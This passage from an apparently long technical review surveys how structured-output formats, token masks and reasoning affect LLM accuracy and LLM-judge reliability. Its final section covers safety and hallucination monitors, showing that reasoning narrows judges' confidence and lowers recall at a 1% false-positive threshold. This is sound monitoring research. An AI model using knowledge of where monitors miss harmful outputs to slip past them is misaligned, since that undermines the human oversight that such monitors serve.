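Across the six open-weight models, requesting the format lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and masking lowered them by a further 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of six models, three tasks and four formats, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of those, the effect appeared with the request alone. The other three showed it only with masking, which is few enough to be chance. Most of the loss remained even with examples or a description of the schema in the prompt.

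Format requests may lower accuracy partly because they make models write less. Across about 110,000 pairs of responses, 71% of the formatted ones were shorter than the free-text version, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Models were most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when the format made the response much shorter or much longer, and this pattern was nearly the same with and without a mask. If the shortening causes the errors, part of the apparent loss of accuracy from JSON is due to less reasoning. But this is only a correlation, and some kinds of question may produce both the change in length and the errors.

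The three newest commercial models lost no accuracy when asked for a set format. All three are among their makers' smaller or cheaper models, so the result isn't confined to the most capable systems. Some of them gained more than 10 points on logic puzzles, apparently because the template had them work through the clues in order.

GPT-5.4 nano's loss of 15.9 points came from masks for formats other than JSON. When the mask enforced XML on maths problems, the model's accuracy fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problems. The older GPT-5 nano did not have this problem with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output mainly on JSON.

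*Inference for Reasoning Models* instead attributes the loss of accuracy to the mask, based on tests of three open-weight models on 200 GSM8K problems. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.9% in free text, 80.5% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 55.2% when a mask enforced it. Masking lowered Qwen3 8B's score by only 1.2 points and gpt-oss-20b's by 4.4, and both models scored higher when the prompt asked for JSON than in free text.

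The Llama result is hard to reconcile with that of Geng and colleagues, who found that masks slightly improved the same model on the same benchmark. The cause must therefore be the prompt, the schema or the software, not masking itself. A model asked for JSON without a mask can still write out its working first. A mask that applies from the first token prevents this, so it may remove reasoning that the model would otherwise have written.

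Nguyen and colleagues saw that models did this, but some of their comparisons avoid the problem. Those comparisons kept the prompt and the required format fixed, as the no-harm proof requires, and let the model reason freely before applying the mask to a short JSON answer. On Last Letter, a mask that enforced only the JSON changed accuracy by no more than 1.2 points for nine of the ten models. The exception, Qwen3.5 2B, gained 12.9 points.

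Adding a rule that the answer must have four letters raised accuracy by another 1 to 17.4 points. In one case, a model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but wrote the answer as "oya". The rule changed the answer to "oyaa".

Some models did much worse when they had to reason inside the JSON. Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% on Last Letter when it reasoned in free text and then wrote masked JSON, but only 2.0% when the mask covered the reasoning too. Qwen3.5 9B, a newer model, scored 92.8% and 88.9% in the same two conditions.

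Some of the other gains in these experiments come from how responses were scored. Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K rose from 0% to 86.7% when a mask enforced JSON, because almost none of its responses parsed without the mask and Nguyen and colleagues count unparsed responses as wrong. Lee and colleagues would probably have recovered many of those answers and found a much smaller gain.

### Large schemas and small models

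A prompt that asks for a complicated JSON object is usually longer than one that asks for a plain answer. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, checked whether the length alone does the damage. He wrote a detailed JSON prompt that asked the model to restate the problem, list the known values, choose an approach and verify each step. A second prompt asked for the same things in ordinary prose. On 100 hard competition maths problems, the average accuracies were:

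| Model | Short prompt (%) | Detailed prose (%) | Detailed JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The longer prompt accounts for 8 or 9 points of the two weaker models' losses, and the JSON for the rest. But Haiku's loss came mostly from a 2,048-token limit. Almost half of its JSON responses ran out of tokens, and when Fan raised the limit to 8,192, its accuracy rose to 84.0%. This helps explain why Lee and colleagues, who used simpler schemas, found no loss in the same model. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one, so the limit can't explain its loss.

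GPT-4o-mini's score also fell as the schema grew. It scored 58.3% when the JSON had a single reasoning field before the answer, about the same as in free text. It scored 47.1% with a structured list of steps and 36.3% with the full schema.

Removing the reasoning field had a larger effect on GPT-4o, which scored 56.3% in free text, 58.7% in JSON with one reasoning field and 17.0% in JSON with only an answer. The JSON was simple in both cases, so nearly all of the loss came from removing the reasoning. The two Claude models did not lose accuracy with the answer-only schema. This may be because no token mask stopped them from writing out their working before the JSON.

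Fan argues that a model with capacity to spare can handle the format and the problem together, while a model near its limit cannot. Sonnet's original results fit this, but when he later repeated its test with the full schema, its score fell from 93% to 60% and 63%. He attributes the change to the provider's servers, but the drop still makes Sonnet a weak example of a model that formats don't affect. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems, though the difference could be due to chance.

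*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop, on synthetic problems in arithmetic, logic and similar skills. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in the other a mask enforced a JSON object with only an answer field. The mask raised the share of valid responses from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. On two-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%.

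The mask made more responses valid, but it also raised the share that fit the schema and were wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%. A developer who tracked only validity would miss this increase. Software can detect broken JSON and try again, but a schema check doesn't catch a wrong answer in valid JSON. However, much of the correct content that the mask replaced was already unusable because its JSON didn't fit the schema. If an answer must be both right and valid to count, the mask lowered accuracy only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

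The effect also varied between models. SmolLM2 1.7B did better with the mask because it was poor at writing JSON without one. Its accuracy changed when Ray switched masking software.

In another test, Qwen2.5 1.5B turned meeting requests into calendar entries. It was right 91.5% of the time when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when a mask enforced the schema, even though every response in both conditions was valid. Almost all the additional errors were wrong durations, such as a 180-minute entry for a 30-minute meeting.

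This loss is puzzling because the task needs hardly any reasoning. According to the no-harm proof, a mask that blocked only invalid text could not have caused it, so either the prompts differed or the mask blocked responses that the validator would have accepted. For example, masking software often fixes the order and spacing of the fields, while a validator ignores both. Ray's experiment does not isolate the cause, but it shows why an engineer should test a mask even when the model already produces valid output.

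### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If a format interferes with reasoning, letting the model finish reasoning before it has to use the format should help. Two-call generation separates the two completely, because the first prompt never mentions the format. Tam and colleagues found that it performed nearly as well as answering in natural language for most of their models.

Lee and colleagues compared two remedies with ordinary single-call formatting, using the same 72 combinations of model, task and format:

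| Remedy | Average change (points) | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two calls | +6.8 | 42 of 72 | 2 of 72 (3%) |
| Thinking mode | +9.2 | 43 of 72 | 11 of 72 (15%) |

Thinking mode helped more on average but carried a greater risk of making results worse. Eight of the 11 combinations it made worse involved logic puzzles. Thinking mode helps even though the model has already seen the format request, probably because the request barely affects the reasoning trace. The traces were about as long with a format as without one, and less than 3% of their sentences mentioned formatting.

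On writing tasks, asking for LaTeX lowered GPT-5.2's quality scores by 5 to 16 points. Removing the markup before scoring made little difference, so its appearance alone does not explain the drop. Using two calls recovered only part of the loss, and thinking mode did not reliably help.

Using two calls roughly doubles the number of tokens, and the second call can introduce its own errors. Nguyen and colleagues show this by converting the same Last Letter reasoning from Qwen3 1.7B in different ways, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the conversion. Accuracy was 60.7% when a larger model extracted the answer as plain text and 68.9% when it wrote the answer in JSON under a mask that also required four letters.

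The second call may also solve part of the problem. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, two calls sometimes beat free text, by as much as 8 points on the science questions. The second model may only make the first one's answer easier to read, but it could also change the answer.

A less expensive alternative to two calls is to have the model reason freely and then write the JSON in the same response, with the mask applied only to the JSON. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, this added fewer than 15 tokens and slightly outperformed two calls on GSM8K for all nine models they compared. Fan tried a similar two-phase prompt without a mask. It recovered about 80% of the accuracy that Haiku had lost with the detailed JSON and 87% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost.

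Some interfaces prevent a model from reasoning before it answers. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer the hard maths problems through a tool call, the model sent the call with no reasoning and scored 10%, compared with 60% in free text. It scored 59% when Fan let it reason in one turn and call the tool in the next.

### What each study held constant

The studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest, because they compared different things.

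| Study | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | Prompt and format, and sometimes the mask and field order | Problems and model |
| Kurt, on JSON | Mask | Prompt, format and reasoning field |
| Geng and colleagues | Mask | Prompt, format and reasoning field |
| Lee and colleagues | Format request, then mask | Problems, scoring and a place for reasoning |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Mask | Prompt and format, plus the reasoning itself in the two-call tests |
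| Fan | Prose or JSON | Problems and the steps the prompt asked for |
| Ray | Requested JSON or an enforced schema | Problems and model |

When the prompt, the format and the room for reasoning stay the same, masking usually changes accuracy by a few points at most, and often improves it. The Llama result in *Inference for Reasoning Models* and Ray's calendar test are exceptions that nobody has fully explained. The largest losses appear when the format also shortens the reasoning, moves it after the answer or removes it.

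Controlling for such differences can make an apparent effect disappear. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks. A simple comparison of scores showed gains on some tasks and losses on others. They then used causal inference, a set of statistical methods for separating causes from associations, and found that the format had no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o.

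The effect of masking also depends on how a model was trained. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with models further trained to follow instructions. Masking often helped the base models. It often hurt the instruction-trained models on tasks that required them to write an answer, but not on classification.

### From solving problems to judging answers

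How far these results apply to judges depends on how much judging resembles problem solving. To grade the bakery problem, a judge has to redo the subtraction, and a format that leaves no room for intermediate steps could make the judge less accurate, as it did GPT-4o. Deciding whether a comment is rude is more like the classification tasks, where formats did little harm and sometimes helped.

Masks probably help judges less than Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest. The four-letter rule helped because it excluded many wrong answers. A schema that permits both "correct" and "incorrect" can prevent formatting errors, but it doesn't rule out the wrong verdict.

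A judge's loss of accuracy would also be harder to notice. A model that has to guess the last letters of four names will almost always be wrong, which is why scores in JSON mode fell close to zero, but a judge that guesses between two equally common verdicts is right half the time. If losing its reasoning lowered a judge's accuracy from 80% to 60%, it might still look like a mediocre judge, even though it had lost two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

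## Experiments that remove a judge's reasoning before the verdict

In G-Eval, an early language-model judging method from 2023, the model drafts a list of evaluation steps, and the judge then reads them and outputs only a number. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, found that ChatGPT's ratings consistently correlated better with human ratings when it was asked to explain them than when it gave only a number. The drafted evaluation steps did not always help.

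Asking a model to explain its rating might improve the rating even when the explanation comes afterward, because the model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. Several later experiments avoid this ambiguity by comparing judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only a verdict. Their results look contradictory, mainly because the judges had different kinds of tasks.

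### Checks the judge has to work out

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models whose thinking mode can be switched on or off under the same prompt. The models picked the better of two answers from RewardBench, a benchmark where the better answer is known. Its four parts are Chat, Chat Hard (where the differences are subtle), Safety and Reasoning (mostly maths and programming). Every pair appeared in both orders, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

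The researchers also tried to improve the judge without thinking. They gave it seven worked examples, a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Another version combined three attempts. These are the accuracies for the largest model, Qwen3 4B, with the average computation relative to the plain judge:

| Setup | Chat (%) | Chat Hard (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) | Computation |
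|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| Off, three attempts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3.0 |
| Off, seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2 |
| Off, reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4 |
| Off, rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| Thinking on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8 |

Thinking added 19 points on both Chat Hard and Reasoning. On Reasoning, it eliminated more than four fifths of the judge's errors. As in the bakery problem, the judge has to check whether a step is right before it can say which answer in these pairs is better. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because combining three attempts used more computation than thinking but added only about a point on average.

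Thinking helped little on tasks the model was too weak to check. Qwen3 0.6B improved from 51.5% to 70.3% on Reasoning, but only from 44.5% to 46.6% on Chat Hard, which is still worse than guessing. The 1.7B model gained 13.5 points on Chat Hard and almost nothing on Safety. On a sample of a multilingual version of the benchmark, Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking raised the average score from 75.6% to 84.5%.

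These gains come from a mode that the model's developers trained for reasoning. Asking an ordinary model for a sentence or two of explanation is a much weaker intervention and may not have the same effect. Switching the mode off also doesn't always remove all the reasoning, because the model can still reason in its visible answer if the prompt allows it.

### Answers the judge only has to match

*SLMJury* appears to find the opposite for maths. Two models each answered 32,412 questions in maths, science and general reasoning, and 16 small judges marked all 64,824 answers as correct or incorrect. Thirteen of the judges could give both a quick verdict in at most 10 tokens and a reasoned one. Quick verdicts were more accurate on maths for 8 of the 13, while reasoned verdicts were more accurate on general reasoning for 8 of the 13.

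However, both prompts gave the judge the correct answer and told it to consider only the solution's final answer. For the bakery problem, such a judge would only have to compare the correct answer, 37, with the solution's answer, 42. It wouldn't have to find the wrong subtraction or do any arithmetic.

Reasoning can make a judge less accurate even when it has the correct answer to compare against. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school maths problems, Qwen2.5 3B was 96.0% accurate when it gave quick verdicts and 85.5% accurate when it reasoned first. The additional errors were concentrated in solutions that were partly right but had the wrong final answer. The judge followed the plausible steps and accepted the conclusion.

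The judges that did better on maths when they reasoned before the verdict all had 3 billion parameters or fewer. Llama 3.2 1B improved the most, from 31.5% to 74.9% on GSM8K. Without reasoning, its verdicts were less accurate than chance, so it was failing at the comparison itself.

On general reasoning, some of the gains were large:

| Judge | Task | Quick verdict (%) | Reasoned verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
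| Qwen3 4B | WinoGrande: what a pronoun refers to | 71.4 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA: questions about common misconceptions | 56.4 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HellaSwag: the likeliest continuation of a text | 55.4 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WinoGrande | 91.6 | 75.5 |

*SLMJury* attributes the gains to the common sense that these questions require. But the judge had the right option here too, so it didn't need to answer the question itself. Perhaps the difficulty was finding the final answer in a rambling solution. A maths solution usually ends with a number that is easy to spot, whereas a solution to a multiple-choice question may discuss every option.

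The strongest judges also seem to reach a ceiling. On HellaSwag, nine results from six judges, some without reasoning and some with it, all lie between 79.2% and 79.7%. It is more likely that about a fifth of the reference verdicts are wrong than that all six judges have the same amount of common sense. For instance, the software that extracted the solvers' answers may have misread some of them. Such errors would lower the scores in both conditions, so the large differences should remain, but a difference of about a point means little.

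Reasoning before the verdict made less difference for the larger judges. Quick verdicts scored 2 to 3 points higher than reasoned ones on maths for Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, and the two scored within a point of each other on general reasoning. The maths difference isn't purely an effect of reasoning, because the Qwen3 judges always took the most likely token for quick verdicts but sampled at random when reasoning.

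When an answer key exists, a competent judge can usually check a final answer against it and give a one-word verdict. *SLMJury* didn't test judges without a key, which is when a wrong subtraction is easiest to miss, so its results don't justify stopping judges from reasoning about maths in general.

### Preferences without an answer key

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured whether judges contradict themselves, which requires no answer key. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and asked 13 judges to compare every pair of answers in both orders. A judge contradicts itself if it prefers the answer shown first both times.

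In the easy set, the six answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, which is closer to what happens when a judge's verdicts are used for training. The standard prompt asked for an explanation followed by A, B or a tie. A second prompt forbade any explanation. The table shows the percentage of pairs with inconsistent verdicts, so lower is better.

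| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |
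| Average of all 13 | 14.7 | 16.6 | 41.3 | 43.6 |

Removing the explanation made 10 of the 13 judges less consistent on the easy set, but only 7 of the 13 on the hard set. The averages barely changed, but some individual judges changed by more than 20 points in one direction or more than 10 in the other. Chance variation between runs is too small to explain these changes. When Feng and colleagues ran two of the judges ten times each, the rate typically varied by less than 0.3 points.

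They suggest that weaker models need the explanation and stronger ones don't. This fits the results for Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3, but not GPT-4o-mini, which was the second least consistent judge on the hard set yet improved without explanations.

A more consistent judge also isn't necessarily more accurate. A judge that called every pair a tie would never contradict itself, so a prompt that led to more ties would appear to improve the judge. Feng and colleagues do show that less consistent judges tend to make more errors on questions with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.89). But that correlation compares different judges, so it doesn't establish that DeepSeek-V3 became more accurate when it gave verdicts without explanations.

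*PRIMEAPE* compares verdicts with human preferences instead. Annotators compared the answers in 2,205 pairs, in seven languages, and gave separate verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve judge models did the same, with either a short rationale before each verdict or none. They gave the five verdicts either in one call or in separate calls. The measure of agreement was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "A", "B" and "tie" so that a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

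With all the criteria in one call, rationales raised the average score by 1.4 points. The net gain came from three judges that often failed to give a valid verdict. Their scores rose by 7.0 points on average, and the share of their verdicts that the software could read rose by 10.9 percentage points. That leaves an average loss of about half a point for the other nine judges, six of which got worse.

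When each criterion had a separate call, rationales lowered the average score by 1.5 points. The largest drop, 4.6 points, was on truthfulness, where one might expect reasoning to help most. Annotators had called 72% of the truthfulness comparisons a tie, and judges generally chose ties much less often than people did. Perhaps a judge that has to write a paragraph about truthfulness alone tends to find some difference to write about. Rationales were about twice as long in separate calls as in joint calls, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

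The judge might also be right about some of those differences. Only one annotator labelled each pair, though another person reviewed the work, and the project excluded examples that needed extensive fact-checking. A judge that caught a subtle error would lose points if the annotator had missed it.

Writing a rationale seldom seems to expose a bad verdict. In *PRIMEAPE*, people read the judges' rationales without seeing the question or the answers, then said which verdict each one supported. When the judge had disagreed with the original annotator, readers picked the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the annotator's only 2% of the time, so the judges had written coherent arguments for the verdicts they then gave.

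*SLMJury* found a similar difference between agreement with people and agreement with other models. It compared Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason before every answer, on two scoring tasks. For 80 conversations, the rank correlation with scores from two much larger models was 0.22 for Phi-4 and 0.57 for the reasoning version. For summaries, the rank correlation with people's scores was 0.52 for Phi-4 and 0.48 for the reasoning version. The first result may reflect habits that reasoning models share, so treating it as evidence of better judgement would be risky.

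### Rubrics in place of reasoning

A judge may lack a standard to apply, and longer thinking won't necessarily provide one. On RewardBench's Safety pairs, Qwen3 4B scored 95.3% with a rubric and thinking off, and 87.7% with thinking on and no rubric. The gap was larger for the 1.7B model, which scored 84.5% and 71.7% in the same two conditions. The 0.6B model did slightly worse with the rubric than without it, apparently because it couldn't apply the criteria.

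The safety rubrics describe what a correct refusal contains. They penalise hedging and repeating harmful material, and they also cover refusing a harmless request. A judge can't work out this policy from the two answers. The 4B model scored higher on Safety with either seven labelled examples or a reference answer than it did with thinking, and both of these also convey some of the policy.

The 95.3% may be optimistic for a deployed judge. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, and the Safety subsets differ in whether the model should refuse, so the choice of rubric could have indicated the kind of case. In deployment, someone would have to sort the cases first or write one rubric that covers them all. The main comparison also omits a judge with both a rubric and thinking, which might have done better than either alone.

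On Reasoning, the rubric raised the 4B model's accuracy by only 1.5 points, compared with 19 for thinking. A judge told to check every step still has to do the calculations. The reference answer helped more, adding 8.6 points, presumably because the judge could do some of the checking by comparing responses with it.

Feng and colleagues had judges write their own rubric once for each question and then apply it to every pair of answers. This reduced inconsistent verdicts on the hard set by 16.1% in relative terms. They conclude that verdicts are inconsistent partly because judges change their standards from one pair to the next, which they call "situational preference". By comparison, raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high brought only a minor improvement.

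Writing the criteria in advance still takes reasoning, but the judge does it once per question instead of once per verdict. Comparing six answers in pairs, in both orders, takes 30 verdicts, which can all use the same rubric. The developer can also read and correct the rubric before the judging starts, which isn't possible with reasoning that the judge produces for each verdict.

### Resistance to irrelevant influences

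A judge should not change its verdict because of the order of the answers or a claim that most people prefer one of them. Jayarao and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B with several such influences and measured how often its verdict stayed the same. The averages across the four parts of RewardBench were:

| Influence | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
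| Saying that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Naming the supposed writer, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Mentioning a demographic group | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Adding an irrelevant fact, such as volunteering at an animal shelter | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Padding the worse answer (on two parts only) | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Thinking improved every average, though naming the writer swayed the thinking judge slightly more than the non-thinking one on Chat and Chat Hard. The largest gain was for padding, which could matter a lot in practice because longer answers are easy to produce and can look more thorough.

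*SLMJury* gave five judges different personas, such as a strict academic reviewer or a lenient teacher, and compared their accuracy. Reasoning made three judges more sensitive to the persona and two less so. For Phi-4-mini, the accuracy gap between the best and worst persona grew from 1.1 points with quick verdicts to 11.7 with reasoned ones. The strict persona lowered its reasoned accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%, because the judge rejected more correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap shrank from 10.5 points to 6.2.

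These tests measure different things. An animal shelter has no bearing on which answer is better, and reasoning gives a judge a chance to identify it as irrelevant. But a persona is a developer instruction, and a judge that follows it will mark more strictly or leniently. More reasoning gives the judge more opportunity to follow that instruction, even when it conflicts with the task of comparing two numbers.

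### The cost of the extra tokens

Estimates of how much computation reasoning adds vary widely. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, thinking took 1.8 times as much computation as the plain 4B judge, while *SLMJury* reports that quick verdicts can reduce computation by a factor of nearly 800.

The lower figure counts arithmetic operations. A model does about as much arithmetic to read a token as to write one, and a judge's prompt is already long because it includes a question and two full answers. But the model can read the prompt's tokens in parallel, while it has to write tokens one at a time, so waiting time can increase much more than computation.

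The higher figure is the ratio of the two token limits, 8,192 to 10. It assumes, unrealistically for most verdicts, that the judge uses its whole allowance and that reading the prompt adds nothing to the total.

For example, suppose a provider charges five times as much for each token the judge writes as for each token it reads. With a 2,000-token prompt and a 10-token verdict, adding 1,000 tokens of reasoning before the verdict makes the judgment cost 3.4 times as much (the price of reading 7,050 tokens instead of 2,050). The ratio would be far higher with a short prompt and long reasoning. Paying for reasoning on every verdict is worthwhile when the judge grades maths without an answer key, but may bring no benefit when it only compares two numbers.

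### Verdict-first JSON and newer judges

A judge that puts its verdict first in JSON does no visible reasoning before the verdict, just like a judge limited to a single word. The verdict-only results should therefore be a reasonable guide to the accuracy of verdict-first judges, although the request for a reason may have its own effect. If so, putting the verdict first would reduce accuracy most when the judge has to check a chain of steps, and only a little when it has an answer key.

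That remains a prediction, because *SLMJury*, *PRIMEAPE* and Feng and colleagues vary whether the judge reasons but not where the reason appears in its output. None of them compares JSON with free text while keeping the reasoning the same. *PRIMEAPE* comes closest, with three prompts that differ in wording and output format. The same judge ranked first with all three prompts in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion. A developer who tests judges with one format and deploys them with another could easily pick the wrong judge.

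The format also affected how many verdicts were usable. When the judges gave all five verdicts in one call without rationales, 76.9% of their outputs followed the requested format exactly, but a more forgiving parser recovered 90.5% of the verdicts. A strict parser would have discarded many readable verdicts. Constrained decoding could prevent this loss without changing the judges' reasoning.

The judges in these experiments are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro may indicate what to expect from the newest models in which developers can't turn off thinking, because it also reasons before its visible answer. When Feng and colleagues didn't allow it to explain its verdicts, its rate of inconsistent verdicts rose by 1.0 point on the easy set and fell by 0.6 points on the hard one.

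## How reasoning changes a judge's confidence and its alarms at a fixed threshold

The experiments on judges so far covered only the verdict a judge printed. A judge also assigns a probability to every verdict it could have printed, and an engineer needs those probabilities to set an alarm threshold. Reasoning tends to push them towards 0% or 100%, whether the verdict is right or wrong. Reasoning can therefore make a monitor right more often overall but cause it to catch fewer harmful outputs when the engineer limits its false alarms.

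### Reading the verdict distribution

To read a yes-or-no verdict distribution, the software stops at the point where the verdict comes next and looks up the probability of each possible token. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up every token that spells "yes", does the same for "no", and takes the ratio:

P(yes) = p(yes tokens) / (p(yes tokens) + p(no tokens))

Suppose a judge has to say whether the bakery solution is correct, and it gives 0.50 to "No", 0.04 to "no" with a leading space, 0.36 to "Yes" and 0.10 to tokens that aren't verdicts. Among the verdict tokens, the probability of "no" is 0.54 / 0.90, or 60%. A judge that always takes the most likely token prints "No", and it would print the same word if the probability were 99%. An engineer can count errors from the printed verdicts alone, but can't use them to decide which of two "No" verdicts to check first.

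Some commercial interfaces show only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely verdict may be missing from the list altogether.

### The mean score and the most likely score

For a numerical score, an engineer can take the most likely number or the mean, which weights each number by its probability. Suppose a judge scores two essays from 1 to 5:

| | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 3 | 10% | 35% |
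| Probability of 4 | 60% | 60% |
| Probability of 5 | 30% | 5% |
| Most likely score | 4 | 4 |
| Mean score | 4.2 | 3.7 |

The essays tie on the most likely score, although the judge leans towards a 5 for A and a 3 for B. *TrustJudge* identifies this loss of information as a main reason a judge's scores contradict its own direct comparisons. The mean loses some information too, because a judge split equally between 1 and 5 has the same mean as a judge that is sure of a 3.

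*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared taking the mean of a judge's probability distribution over verdicts with taking its most likely verdict. The mean consistently did better, whether judges scored single answers, compared pairs or ranked longer lists. It needs almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the probabilities.

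In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that the mean usually does better. But the best score range (1 to 5 or 1 to 10, for example) varied between judges and datasets, so the engineer still has to test different ranges.

The probabilities of small judges can be less useful. *Who can we trust?* (2026) had such judges compare summaries in pairs and built rankings from either the winners or the probabilities. The rankings based on winners were often as good or better. For DeepSeek-LLM 7B, the correlation with human rankings was 0.36 using winners and 0.33 using probabilities. The probabilities were inconsistent from one pair to the next, which added noise to the ranking.

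### What a written explanation does to the spread

Taking the mean of a judge's score distribution accounts for the judge's uncertainty only if the distribution reflects it. Wang and colleagues found that prompting a judge to reason can make this distribution much narrower, and that this often made its judgments worse. When the distribution is narrow, the mean is close to the most likely score, so using the mean instead makes little difference.

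Newer models with a trained thinking mode show the same narrowing. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) had models rate emotion in videos on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen 3 Omni typically put almost all the probability on one score with thinking on, and spread it more widely with thinking off (or at the minimum setting, for Gemini 3).

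The narrowing occurs because the judge writes its reasoning before its verdict. Once it has written that an output is harmful, it is nearly certain to give that verdict, however doubtful the reasoning was. So *Cherry-pick Override* couldn't use the probabilities at the verdict field to tell whether judges that picked a side had nearly answered "conflicting". A judge could have considered that answer while reasoning and still given it a low probability at the verdict.

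The doubt hasn't necessarily gone. It may lie in which reasoning the judge happens to write. The probability of verdict V for a prompt x is an average over all the reasoning R that the judge might produce:

P(V | x) = sum over all R of P(R | x) × P(V | x, R)

Suppose seven in ten of a judge's reasoning traces conclude that an output is harmful and put the probability of harm at 99%, while the other three conclude the opposite and put it at 1%. The average is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 70%, but an engineer who runs the judge once sees either 99% or 1%.

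### Recall at a 1% false-positive rate

Reasoning's effect on the threshold is the important question for a monitor. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested this effect on two tasks. In safety detection, the model decides whether a user's prompt or another model's response is unsafe. In hallucination detection, it reads a question, a reference text and an answer, and decides whether the text supports the answer.

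They tested three kinds of model:

- ordinary Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which reasoned only when the prompt asked for it
- QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, all trained to reason by default
- models fine-tuned for the task, namely a Llama 3 8B safety classifier and the Lynx hallucination detectors

To switch off reasoning in the models that reason by default, they inserted an empty reasoning trace.

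The software read the verdict the same way in both conditions. Without reasoning, it added the unfinished JSON `{"classification": "` to the end of the prompt and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. With reasoning, it added the same field after the model had finished reasoning. The format of the verdict therefore can't explain the difference, since both conditions used JSON and the same two labels. The prompts for the ordinary models did differ slightly, because the reasoning prompt had to ask for reasoning and show an example of it.

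The table gives averages weighted by the size of each test set. Accuracy uses a threshold of 50%, and recall uses a stricter threshold that flags at most 1% of the harmless or faithful examples.

| Task and model | Accuracy, no reasoning (%) | Accuracy, reasoning (%) | Recall, no reasoning (%) | Recall, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |
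| Safety: ordinary Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 77.7 | 31.8 | 29.5 |
| Safety: Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| Safety: QwQ-32B | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| Safety: DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 81.9 | 80.2 | 39.9 | 22.3 |
| Hallucination: Lynx 8B | 71.9 | 83.0 | 46.5 | 35.4 |
| Hallucination: Lynx 70B | 76.4 | 86.5 | 56.0 | 52.7 |
| Hallucination: QwQ-32B | 81.4 | 85.8 | 51.8 | 39.2 |
| Hallucination: K2-Think | 83.1 | 85.7 | 54.4 | 53.3 |

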